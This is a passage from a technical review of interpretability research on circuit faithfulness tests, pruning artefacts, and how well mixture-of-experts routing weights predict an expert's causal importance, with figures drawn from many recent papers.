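Removal tests measure whether the listed parts are necessary, and keep-only tests whether they are sufficient. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) pairs F with a score for necessity,

$$N(C) = \frac{Y(\text{normal}) - Y(C \text{ removed})}{Y(\text{normal}) - Y(\text{altered})}$$

where removing C means giving its connections their values from the altered prompt and leaving the rest of the model alone. If the parts simply add up, F and N are equal, because what C contributes when kept is exactly what the model loses when C goes. They differ when listed and unlisted parts interact. For one of two AND partners, F is 0 and N is 100%. For one of two OR partners, F is 100% and N is 0. Reporting both scores therefore shows something about the tail that neither score shows alone.

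Papers also define "completeness" differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it for the share of the behaviour that remains after an experimenter removes the circuit, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0. Wang and colleagues use it for a test of whether the circuit keeps matching the model under further damage.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, found a very large gap between what breaks a behaviour and what reproduces it. They gave four models pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". The first calls for a person and the second for a thing. The score was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. They ranked connections by EAP-IG, found the smallest list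 that reached 85%, and separately removed the top 20 connections from the full model:

| Model | Connections needed for 85% | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Faithfulness without the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 1.4% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 3.1% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 5.6% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 1.5% | 58% |

The last column comes from removing other groups of 20 from the top 200, some with neighbouring ranks and some chosen at random. None did nearly as much damage as the top 20, so the ranking did identify important connections. But reproducing the behaviour takes between 67 and 840 times as many connections as breaking it. Qwen's 12,017 connections are the second-longest list of the four, even though they are the smallest share of a model's total, at 1.7%.

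The top 20 probably have such a large effect because they include the route by which information about the verb enters the rest of the network. The sentences in a pair differ only in the verb, and the connection from the input to the first feed-forward block had one of the highest scores. Punzo and colleagues found that this block adds little directly to the preference for people over things, which comes mostly from later feed-forward blocks. Cutting the route from the verb to those later blocks would destroy the behaviour, however many components work on the information afterwards.

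This would also explain why Punzo and colleagues found no circuit scoring above 6% when they removed the top 20 connections and searched the rest. They take this as evidence against a strong backup circuit, but a backup further along would have received no information. The top 20 are a good guide to where to intervene, but they leave out nearly all of how the model chooses a noun.

The 85% also applies only to sentences that the models handled correctly. Each model got both sentences right in 45% to 50% of the pairs, and Punzo and colleagues discarded the other pairs before searching.

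Removal can also damage a task because the listed parts matter to every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* built circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks in five models, then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. Removing a task's own circuit generally did more harm than removing random components of the same types. But when the circuits were built with the scoring method EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. Lists of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks. A removal test on whole heads and blocks therefore needs an unrelated task as a control. Otherwise, a list of general-purpose parts will look like the mechanism for whatever task the researcher picked.

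### What replaces the missing parts

Miller and colleagues (2024) retested three published circuits and found that their scores depended heavily on how the experimenter switched off the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit for the name task as a set of heads with particular connections between them. But in the test that gave 87%, they switched off only the heads outside the circuit, so the listed heads could still affect each other through connections that the circuit leaves out. When Miller and colleagues switched off those connections too, the circuit produced close to 150% of the full model's logit difference, presumably because some of the missing connections normally reduce it.

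They also found that the average hides wide variation between prompts. On some, the circuit recovered more than 10,000% of the logit difference, and few were near 100%. The result also depends on how the average is calculated. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 1 nats on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 3. Both average 2.5 nats, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the circuit recovers 50% of the margin on one prompt and 300% on the other, an average of 175%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, which can make a circuit look accurate even if it is wrong on every prompt.

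The second circuit completes Python documentation in a tiny model. In the original test, it was right on 58% of prompts, slightly more than the full model's 56%. The circuit's definition includes the token positions each connection uses, but the original test did not enforce them. When Miller and colleagues did, the score fell sharply. It rose again when they replaced the missing activations with averages instead of values from another prompt.

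The third circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. The original test replaced values outside the circuit with averages. With values from other prompts instead, the score fell to zero. If the model has lost its information about the athlete, it does no better than chance with averages and is right a third of the time, but values from a prompt about another athlete push it towards that athlete's sport. Miller and colleagues don't think this refutes the original study, whose aim was to find where the model looks up the fact. Removing the circuit destroyed performance under both methods.

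They conclude that the choice of replacement values partly defines the task. If an experimenter zeroes everything outside a circuit, the circuit has to determine both that the next word should be a name and which name it should be. If the replacements come from similar sentences, they already contain the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to determine which one. Both tests are valid, but they have different correct answers. The in-context learning circuit's score similarly depended on which prompts supplied the averages.

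Miller and colleagues also got an encouraging result on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the right circuit is certain. Three search methods had done fairly badly on these models in earlier work, but the researchers had defined the right circuit by zeroing and searched for it with values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues made the definition and the search match, all three methods recovered the right circuits perfectly.

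Later studies confirm that scores depend on exactly what the experimenter switches off. Makou and colleagues tested the same list of connections in two ways. In the first test, they kept only the listed connections. In the second, they kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one outgoing connection on the list. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. A high score next to a small diagram of connections may therefore come from a test that kept more connections than the diagram shows.

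The reference value can change the ranking. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by single removals, a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time with zeros, 75% with averages, 69% with values from other prompts, and 70% with random values of matching mean and spread. Some conclusions hold across reference values. Gong and colleagues' growth score for finding backups stayed between 94% and 97% with all four, and the conclusions of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* held when averages replaced zeros.

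*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) handles this problem sensibly. It fixes a set of heads and reports the effects of removing them and of patching them in two directions, without assuming that one correct circuit exists independent of the method.

### How a small circuit can score well and be false

A search that minimises circuit size can exploit the damage it does to the rest of the network. The best evidence comes from models designed to be easy to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

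For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that kept the loss below a target. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The search learned an on/off switch for every node and fixed the nodes that were off at their average activation over the training text. It found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution did. At the same loss, circuits in the weight-sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models.

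Gao and colleagues have evidence for their circuits besides their small size. Removing the few listed nodes severely damaged the full model's performance. They also used the circuit for closing nested lists to predict the full model's mistakes. This circuit detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. If the model counts this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit also implied that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model use too many brackets, and it did. Successful predictions about the full model are much stronger evidence than a high score on the prompts used to find the circuit.

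A later replication trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and mostly confirmed the finding about size. On two of its three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model with the same loss. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. But the replication found that the pruned circuits differed from the original models in several ways.

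One test searched for a circuit that would produce a behaviour the model had no reason to have. The real task was to continue a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". The nonsense version required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task takes fewer nodes, but the full model doesn't do the nonsense task, so those 30 nodes can't be its mechanism for doing it. The search had in effect built a new program out of the model's parts. High accuracy and a small number of nodes therefore can't establish that the program existed before pruning.

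Other circuits did the same thing as the full model, but in a different way. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word back to the person's name. The pruned circuit contained none of the nodes that control where this head attends, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the only information the head could copy came from nodes that were active on names and nearly silent elsewhere. As an explanation, the circuit left out the step in which the model finds the name.

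Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node was active on male names in the full model, but in the pruned model it was active on female names, with the opposite sign. Another node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question in the full model, but it separated questions from statements in the pruned model. Labels based on the pruned circuit would be wrong about what these nodes do in the full model.

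The final rescaling also helps small circuits score well, because pruning shrinks the residual stream. Suppose that in the full model 50 nodes each write 1 unit towards the right answer, and the stream has a size of 100. After rescaling, their total is 0.5. If pruning leaves five of those nodes and shrinks the stream to a size of 10, their rescaled total is also 0.5, although each node still writes only 1 unit. When the replication kept the rescaling factor at its full-model value, reaching a given loss required much larger circuits.

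The most serious failure was on new prompts. The model should continue phrases like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The search used only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so two rules give the right answer, either matching the pronoun to the first person or choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Only the first rule works if both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on the original prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must mostly have been using something like the first rule.

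The replication ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. They implemented the wrong rule, but their scores on the original prompts didn't reveal it. Fixing the rescaling factor made the circuits generalise better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so rescaling isn't the whole explanation.

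The replication's author says these results count against the pruning method and have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. Separate evidence supports the training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) counts 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues as individually interpretable, and 9.6% in a sparse model from the replication. The figures for ordinary models were 1.5% and 0.4%.

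The replication also pruned more aggressively than Gao and colleagues did. It set missing nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, though its author later thought that using averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, even a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name would have required around 100 nodes. So the replication doesn't show that the published Python circuits are false, and the successful predictions about nested lists support at least one of them. Gao and colleagues say that their test with averages measures faithfulness imperfectly. Researchers have proposed removing random or adversarially chosen parts instead, which makes this kind of exploitation harder.

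### Shortened explanations on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested a top-1 summary of attention. They trained a two-layer transformer to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The second layer's single head has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues replaced this head's attention with a one-hot version, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position.

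The one-hot model closely matched the original on sentences with familiar patterns of brackets and on new patterns of familiar depth. It did not closely match the original on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. In these cases, the original often gave the right bracket the highest attention weight but still made a mistake because it gave too much weight to other positions. A top-1 summary would correctly name the bracket with the highest weight, but it would lead a reader to expect a right answer because it leaves out the weights that caused the mistake.

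Two other simplifications erred the opposite way. One kept only the few directions in which the head's internal vectors varied most on the training data, and the other replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. With just four directions kept, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but often disagreed with it on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still almost perfect. Features that matter on new inputs may vary little on the training data, so a method that ranks directions by variation will discard them.

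The same thing happened, to a lesser degree, in four-layer models that Friedman and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for tasks that require precise use of earlier text, such as repeating a variable's name. Simplifying one head that seems to do this copying cut agreement on repeated words to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap. Each test simplified only one head, so the results don't show what happens when an explanation simplifies many parts at once.

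Punzo and colleagues tested whole circuits on new inputs. They took the circuits that had scored at least 85% and changed the sentences, the possible answers, or both. The new answers were named people and things instead of common nouns. The table gives accuracy for the full model and then for the circuit:

| Model | New sentences | New answers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85%, 95% | 100%, 69% | 86%, 5% |
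| Gemma 3 4B | 92%, 70% | 100%, 83% | 84%, 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89%, 91% | 100%, 89% | 94%, 17% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84%, 33% | 100%, 79% | 94%, 52% |

Most circuits performed reasonably well with one change, but all performed badly with both, although the full models still succeeded. GPT-2's circuit went from outperforming the full model on new sentences to failing almost completely. The circuits evidently capture part of how these models handle animacy, but the models rely on other parts of the network when the setting changes.

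A circuit can also combine several mechanisms and present them as one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two unrelated tasks in one dataset. One was addition. The other was entity binding, which means answering questions such as which object is in box D after a list of boxes and their contents. They kept the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested each circuit on both tasks:

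| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 92% | −17% |
| Entity binding only | 12% | 60% |
| Half of each | 92% | 70% |

The first two circuits fail on each other's tasks, so the model seems to use a different mechanism for each task. The circuit from the mixed prompts does well on both. In principle, it could consist of a mechanism that the tasks share, but only 28% of its connections appear in both single-task circuits, while 15% appear only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism, or that all its parts work together on any one prompt.

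Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant in each of up to three models. This gave 136 pairs of variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if a circuit did worse on the other variant's prompts than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in seven. For example, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 93% on that task in Qwen2.5-7B, but 27% when the question was about the eighth object.

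The 86 one-way pairs are hard to interpret, because the mechanism for one variant may contain all of the other's and more, or the two may only partly overlap. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are good evidence of separate mechanisms. But the circuit found on each form of a task was a reliable guide to the other form in fewer than a third of the pairs.

Makou and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they changed only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five Pythia models, using rare words, common words, two groups in between and a mixed sample. The circuits contained noticeably different connections, and the circuits for rarer words were larger. Even so, the models seem to copy rare and common words in similar ways. The connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others, and in the four larger models,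 a core that most groups shared was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups made little difference.

Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, so the connections on a list may be accidental. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow either of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six models where removing components directly had confirmed that the rules used different ones.

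The two studies are compatible, since changing word frequency doesn't alter the copying task, while a longer list or a different sentence structure may require extra steps. Both suggest that comparing lists of parts is a poor way to compare mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran the circuits in each pair on each other's prompts. Pairs that transferred both ways had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.54, and pairs that transferred only one way had 0.55, so overlap did not distinguish the two groups.

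## Routing records compared with expert removal

A mixture-of-experts model produces a ranking of its own components as it runs, since the router scores every expert before selecting a few. Anyone who wants a top-k summary only has to save those scores. For a token with input x, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where T is the set of selected experts, $g_i(x)$ is expert i's routing weight and $E_i(x)$ is the vector it computes. A routing record gives T and the weights but not the vectors, and the vectors are what the layer adds up.

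### What a routing weight leaves out

An expert with a large routing weight may add very little to the residual stream. *The Expert Strikes Back* points out that a selected expert's output may still be close to zero, so for its own labels the paper ranks passages by $g_i(x)\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, the length of the weighted output. Output sizes can differ enormously between experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traced extreme values in the residual stream, up to 100,000 times the size of other activations, to a handful of experts in early layers.

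A long vector can also be irrelevant to the answer, for example if it lies at right angles to the direction that separates two tokens' logits. And it can be redundant, because other experts write much the same thing. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, derive a formula that captures all of this for routers whose selected weights add up to one. It gives the change in the next-token loss C when the router's score $s_j$ for a selected expert rises slightly:

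$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = g_j \; \nabla_y C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big)$$

The weight $g_j$ is only one factor. The bracket is the difference between the expert's output and the layer's combined output, so if the two are equal, raising the expert's score changes nothing, however large its weight. The dot product then drops any part of that difference that doesn't affect the loss.

Weights from different models aren't directly comparable either. Chen and Yao (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs eight of 256 experts per layer, in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They found that the top expert gets 0.046 of the router's probability on average and the top eight together get 0.182. The model then rescales the eight weights to add up to one, which raises the top expert's weight to roughly a quarter. OLMoE uses the raw probabilities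 without rescaling. A viewer could therefore show the same expert at 5% or 25%, depending on whether the weights are rescaled.

Chen and Yao also measured how much the weights matter compared with the choice of experts. They kept eight experts running per layer and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Same eight experts, equal weights | 50% |
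| Eight experts drawn using the router's probabilities | 310% |
| Eight experts drawn uniformly at random | 1,667% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Which eight experts are active evidently matters more to the layer's output than how they are weighted, although ignoring the weights still raises perplexity. These results favour listing the whole active set rather than naming only its first member.

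### Does one expert reproduce the layer?

In *MoE Lens*, subtitled "An Expert Is All You Need", Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for naming a single expert. Their main model, DeepSeekMoE, selects six of 64 experts in each layer. They took the residual stream just before the experts, added the top-weighted expert's output, and compared the result with the stream plus all six outputs. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was as high as 0.95 in some layers. The two states also gave nearly identical next-token predictions when converted directly into predictions. They report that perplexity rose by only 5% when the model used one of these experts instead of six.

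The similarity figure is weak evidence because both states contain the same residual stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 0, 0), the top expert adds (0, 1, 0), and all the experts together add (0, 1, 2). The two states, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 2), then have a similarity of 0.98, while the similarity between the expert outputs alone is 0.45. A state with no expert output, (10, 0, 0), also scores 0.98 against the full state. A high score therefore can't show that the top expert stands in for the others unless it is clearly higher than the score for no expert, or for a random one. Chaudhari and colleagues' three experiments don't include either comparison.

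A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, which is not especially close. Two states at that angle differ by a vector at least 31% as long as the full state. If the top expert keeps its normal weight, all of that difference comes from the five omitted experts.

"One expert" also means one *routed* expert. DeepSeekMoE also has two shared experts, which Chaudhari and colleagues set aside because their role is to hold common knowledge. Lowering the number of routed experts from six to one presumably left the shared ones running, so the model would still have had three experts per layer. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced the design, switched off the shared expert in a smaller model and activated one more routed expert instead, but this didn't make up for the loss. That paper also disabled the top-ranked routed experts and found its design more sensitive to this than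 an older design. According to *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025), disabling just a sixteenth of these experts had a significant negative effect.

It's also unclear what rose by 5%. The text of *MoE Lens* refers to perplexity, but the caption of the relevant graph refers to "normalized log perplexity". If the logarithm rose by 5%, a perplexity of 10 would become 11.2, a rise of 12%. That would still be a modest increase for dropping five experts out of six.

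A similar test on another model gave a very different result. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) changed the number of active experts in every layer of OLMoE, which has no shared experts. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Active experts per layer | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
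|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.66 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 15.28 | 48.8% |
| 8 (normal) | 10.89 | 53.9% |
| 16 | 10.75 | 53.1% |
| 64 (all) | 34.44 | 34.7% |

Even with only the top two experts in every layer, OLMoE's perplexity is five times as high as normal, so it certainly needs more than one expert. The difference between the models may come from DeepSeekMoE's shared experts, but nobody has tested this by removing them in the one-expert condition.

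### Do routing statistics predict the effect of removal?

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed experts from OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite to test four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete. These were how often the router selects an expert, its average weight when selected, and the average size and the spread of its activations. At each of 200 token positions, they zeroed the output of the active expert with the highest value of a statistic and recorded the rise in loss. Then they did the same for the active expert with the lowest value. If the statistic is a good guide, removing the expert with the highest value should reliably raise the loss more.

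With five layers in each model, this gave 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, and none passed the significance test. The average difference in damage was always less than 0.23 standard deviations. Jain and Wallace had found a similarly weak link between attention weights and the effect of deleting words.

At least one of the four statistics seems to carry some information. Average activation size had a positive effect in 14 of the 15 layers tested, with a mean of about 0.065 standard deviations. An effect that small would be nearly impossible to detect from 200 positions in one layer, but its sign is consistent enough to suggest that it's real. Average routing weight, the statistic closest to what expert viewers display, had a positive effect in only eight of the 15 layers, about what you'd expect by chance. Neither statistic would be much use for picking out the experts that matter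 for a particular token.

Engmann and colleagues then ranked experts by their weight on the token itself instead of by an average. The highest-weight expert mattered reliably more than the lowest only in OLMoE's last layer, where the difference was 0.231 standard deviations (p = 0.0013). They treat this as the only reliable signal, but it differs little from the results for the averaged statistics. Activation spread in Qwen's last layer had almost the same effect, 0.222, and they rejected it because a second, rank-based test gave p = 0.036. The same test gave p = 0.019 for OLMoE's last layer, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01, so using it consistently would mean accepting both results or rejecting both. Per-token weight had a positive effect in 13 of the 15 layers, so it's probably a weak guide in most layers and a slightly better one in OLMoE's last layer.

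They also tested where routing weight stops predicting an expert's effect. In both OLMoE and Qwen, experts with larger routing weights moved the residual stream further at every layer tested, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 in Qwen. But the distance an expert moved the stream predicted its importance for the logits much less well. In Qwen, the correlation was essentially zero in the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 in the later layers. In OLMoE, it became strong only in the last layer. Routing weight therefore indicates fairly well how far an expert moves the residual stream, but it is a poor measure of whether the prediction depends on that expert.

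### How the top expert can be both enough and dispensable

In a further test on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed the highest-weight experts cumulatively, at one layer and one position at a time. These are the average rises in loss, in nats:

| Experts removed, of eight | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
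| Top 4 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| Top 7 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the five earlier layers, removing all but the lowest-ranked expert raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats, a 9% rise in perplexity. In the last layer, layer 15, the loss rose by 0.431 nats, or 54% in perplexity. Even there, the increase was concentrated in a minority of tokens. The median rise was below 0.02 nats in every layer, but for the worst-affected 5% of tokens in layer 15 it was at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the right token to a fourteenth or less of its original value.

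Together with *MoE Lens*, this result suggests that the top expert is enough on its own, but also that the top seven can be removed with little harm. Both can be true if the experts write much the same thing, so that any one of them is enough, like the OR partners described earlier. Both can also be true if the whole layer has little effect on the prediction at that position, so that it hardly matters whether the top expert is kept or removed. "Handled by expert 12" could therefore refer to one of several interchangeable experts or to an expert that did almost nothing.

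Removing all eight experts would separate the two explanations, but the published test removed at most seven. If the loss stayed flat with all eight gone, the layer would be doing little, and if it rose sharply, the experts would be redundant. Redundancy fits what Engmann and colleagues measured early in the network, where removing one expert moved the residual stream by 0.004 on average, compared with 0.170 in the last layer.

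Yoon and colleagues provide evidence that many predictions hardly depend on the choice of experts. They took correct solutions to hard maths problems by Qwen3-30B-A3B and, at one layer, replaced the router's eight experts with other sets of eight drawn from its 32 highest-scoring ones. Each token got 32 alternative sets. They then compared the probabilities that the sets gave to the token that actually came next. In the last layer, the results depended on how confident the model was on average over the alternatives:

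| Average probability with alternative sets | Share of tokens | With the router's set | With the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or below | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On nearly four-fifths of tokens, almost any plausible set of eight experts would have worked. The choice mattered on the hardest tokens, but the router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. The best of 33 sets will always look good partly through luck, so the 20-point gap overstates how badly the router chose. Luck does not explain the 0.8% rate as easily, so a high routing score on a hard token is not good evidence that the expert was the right one for it.

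This doesn't contradict Chen and Yao's finding that random experts are catastrophic. They drew from all 256 experts and did so in every layer, whereas Yoon and colleagues drew from the router's favourites in one layer. Costs that are small in one layer also add up. Converting Cheng and colleagues' perplexities to nats allows a rough comparison with the removals in OLMoE, although the two studies used different versions of the model:

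| Where experts were dropped | Experts still contributing | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five earlier layers | Lowest-ranked of the eight | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Last layer only | Lowest-ranked of the eight | 0.43 |
| All 16 layers | Top four | 0.34 |
| All 16 layers | Top two | 1.63 |

An average rise in loss of 0.1 nats per layer would multiply perplexity by about five over 16 layers, even though it would look tolerable in a single-layer test.

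Single experts can matter a lot on particular prompts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) switched off the top-weighted expert at one layer at a time, in models with hundreds of experts per layer. On the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing that expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. A top-1 summary of layer 6 would therefore have included an expert that this prediction depended on, which the averages from OLMoE would not have shown.

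### Rescaling the experts that remain

When an experimenter removes some experts, the choice of whether to change the weights of the others can matter more than the removal. Cheng and colleagues disabled the less active half of the experts in every layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Perplexity rose from 9.00 to 17.21 when the remaining selected experts kept their normal weights, and to 258,622 when those weights were scaled up to add to one.

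DeepSeek-V2-Lite, like OLMoE, was trained with raw probabilities that add up to less than one. If the remaining weights add up to 0.2, scaling them to add up to one makes the experts' combined output five times as large as it should be in every layer. For models trained with rescaled weights, using raw probabilities makes the experts' output too small. In Granite-3.1-3B, another model in the study, this raised perplexity from 7.89 to 10,302. Cheng and colleagues predicted from each model's training rule which of four removal methods would do the most damage, and they were right for all five instruction-tuned models.

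Chen and Yao show how the same mistake can make a short list look worse than it is. They kept only the top four of the eight active experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and gave each the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T_m} p_j}$$

where $p_i$ is the router's probability for expert i and $T_m$ is the set of the m highest-scoring experts. The usual practice is to set m to the number of experts kept, here four, so that the weights add up to one. MMLU accuracy then fell from 81.65% to 77.00%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.0% to 88.4%. With m = 16, which makes the weights smaller, the scores were 81.30% and 94.4%, and neither differed significantly from the full model's.

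This is better evidence for a short list than anything in *MoE Lens*, because it comes from running the model on real tasks with half the active experts missing from every layer. But it supports a list of four experts per layer, and only with a weighting that Chen and Yao had to search for. They also found that the best value of m depended on whether they measured perplexity or accuracy. With six experts, perplexity was lowest at m = 8, but MMLU accuracy was nearly two points higher at m = 16. So a small change in perplexity is not a reliable sign that a model can still do the same things.

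### What experts are said to do

Calling one expert "the legal expert" assumes that experts specialise. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that much of the routing goes to generalists. They sorted MMLU questions into nine subject areas and averaged each expert's routing weight in each area. In every layer of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the areas, and kept those with the best combination of high and stable rank. They call these experts a Standing Committee. The committee had two to five members in the layers they highlight, and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight.

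Wang and colleagues recorded the routing at the last token of each prompt, which weakens this evidence for very short lists. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same few words whatever the subject, and if these did, the committee may simply be the experts that handle that ending. Chen and Yao instead recorded every token in a large sample, using a related model, and found that routing was fairly even. The 64 most-used experts for Wikipedia text and for code overlapped by only 16%, less than the 25% expected by chance. The committees also depended on the number of experts per token. When Wang and colleagues repeated the search on OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained.

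Wang and colleagues tested removal by masking the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. But they also rescaled the remaining routing weights. If a committee holds 70% of the weight, rescaling multiplies the other experts' weights by more than three, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this model is very sensitive to such changes. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from losing the committee, amplifying the other experts, or both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the committee with random experts or with equally popular ones.

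Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, also doubt that experts have single specialities, but for a different reason. They think each expert handles several unrelated narrow topics. A layer has far fewer experts than there are topics in text, so each expert must handle more than one. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they are less likely to interfere with one another inside the same expert. The training penalty for uneven use of experts also encourages this mix, since it spreads the tokens of a single document across many experts.

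To test this, they found the 20 sparse features for each expert that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted written descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one speciality should have all 20 features in one cluster, while a random set of 20 would fall into about 16.6 clusters. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so they are somewhat more coherent than random sets but far from single-topic. These counts depend on the number of clusters used, and limiting each feature to one expert may have made the sets more varied.

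*The Expert Strikes Back* defends labels for whole experts. One language model described each expert from the 20 passages where its weighted output was largest. A second model then used the description to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts in the same layer were active. Most experts scored above 0.8 out of 1. The paper argues that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and that researchers missed this because they looked for broad subjects like biology.

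The two findings are easier to reconcile than the papers suggest, because a label based on an expert's strongest outputs is itself a top-k summary and leaves out the rest of the expert's work. OLMoE sends each token to eight of 64 experts, so an average expert processes an eighth of all tokens. One expert in layer 4 has a label about patents and legal citations, but unless its load is far below average, most of the tokens it processes must be something else. Lasy and colleagues' descriptions combine several features and are meant to predict routing in general, but they scored only 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. Descriptions based on which tokens an expert receives scored 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b.

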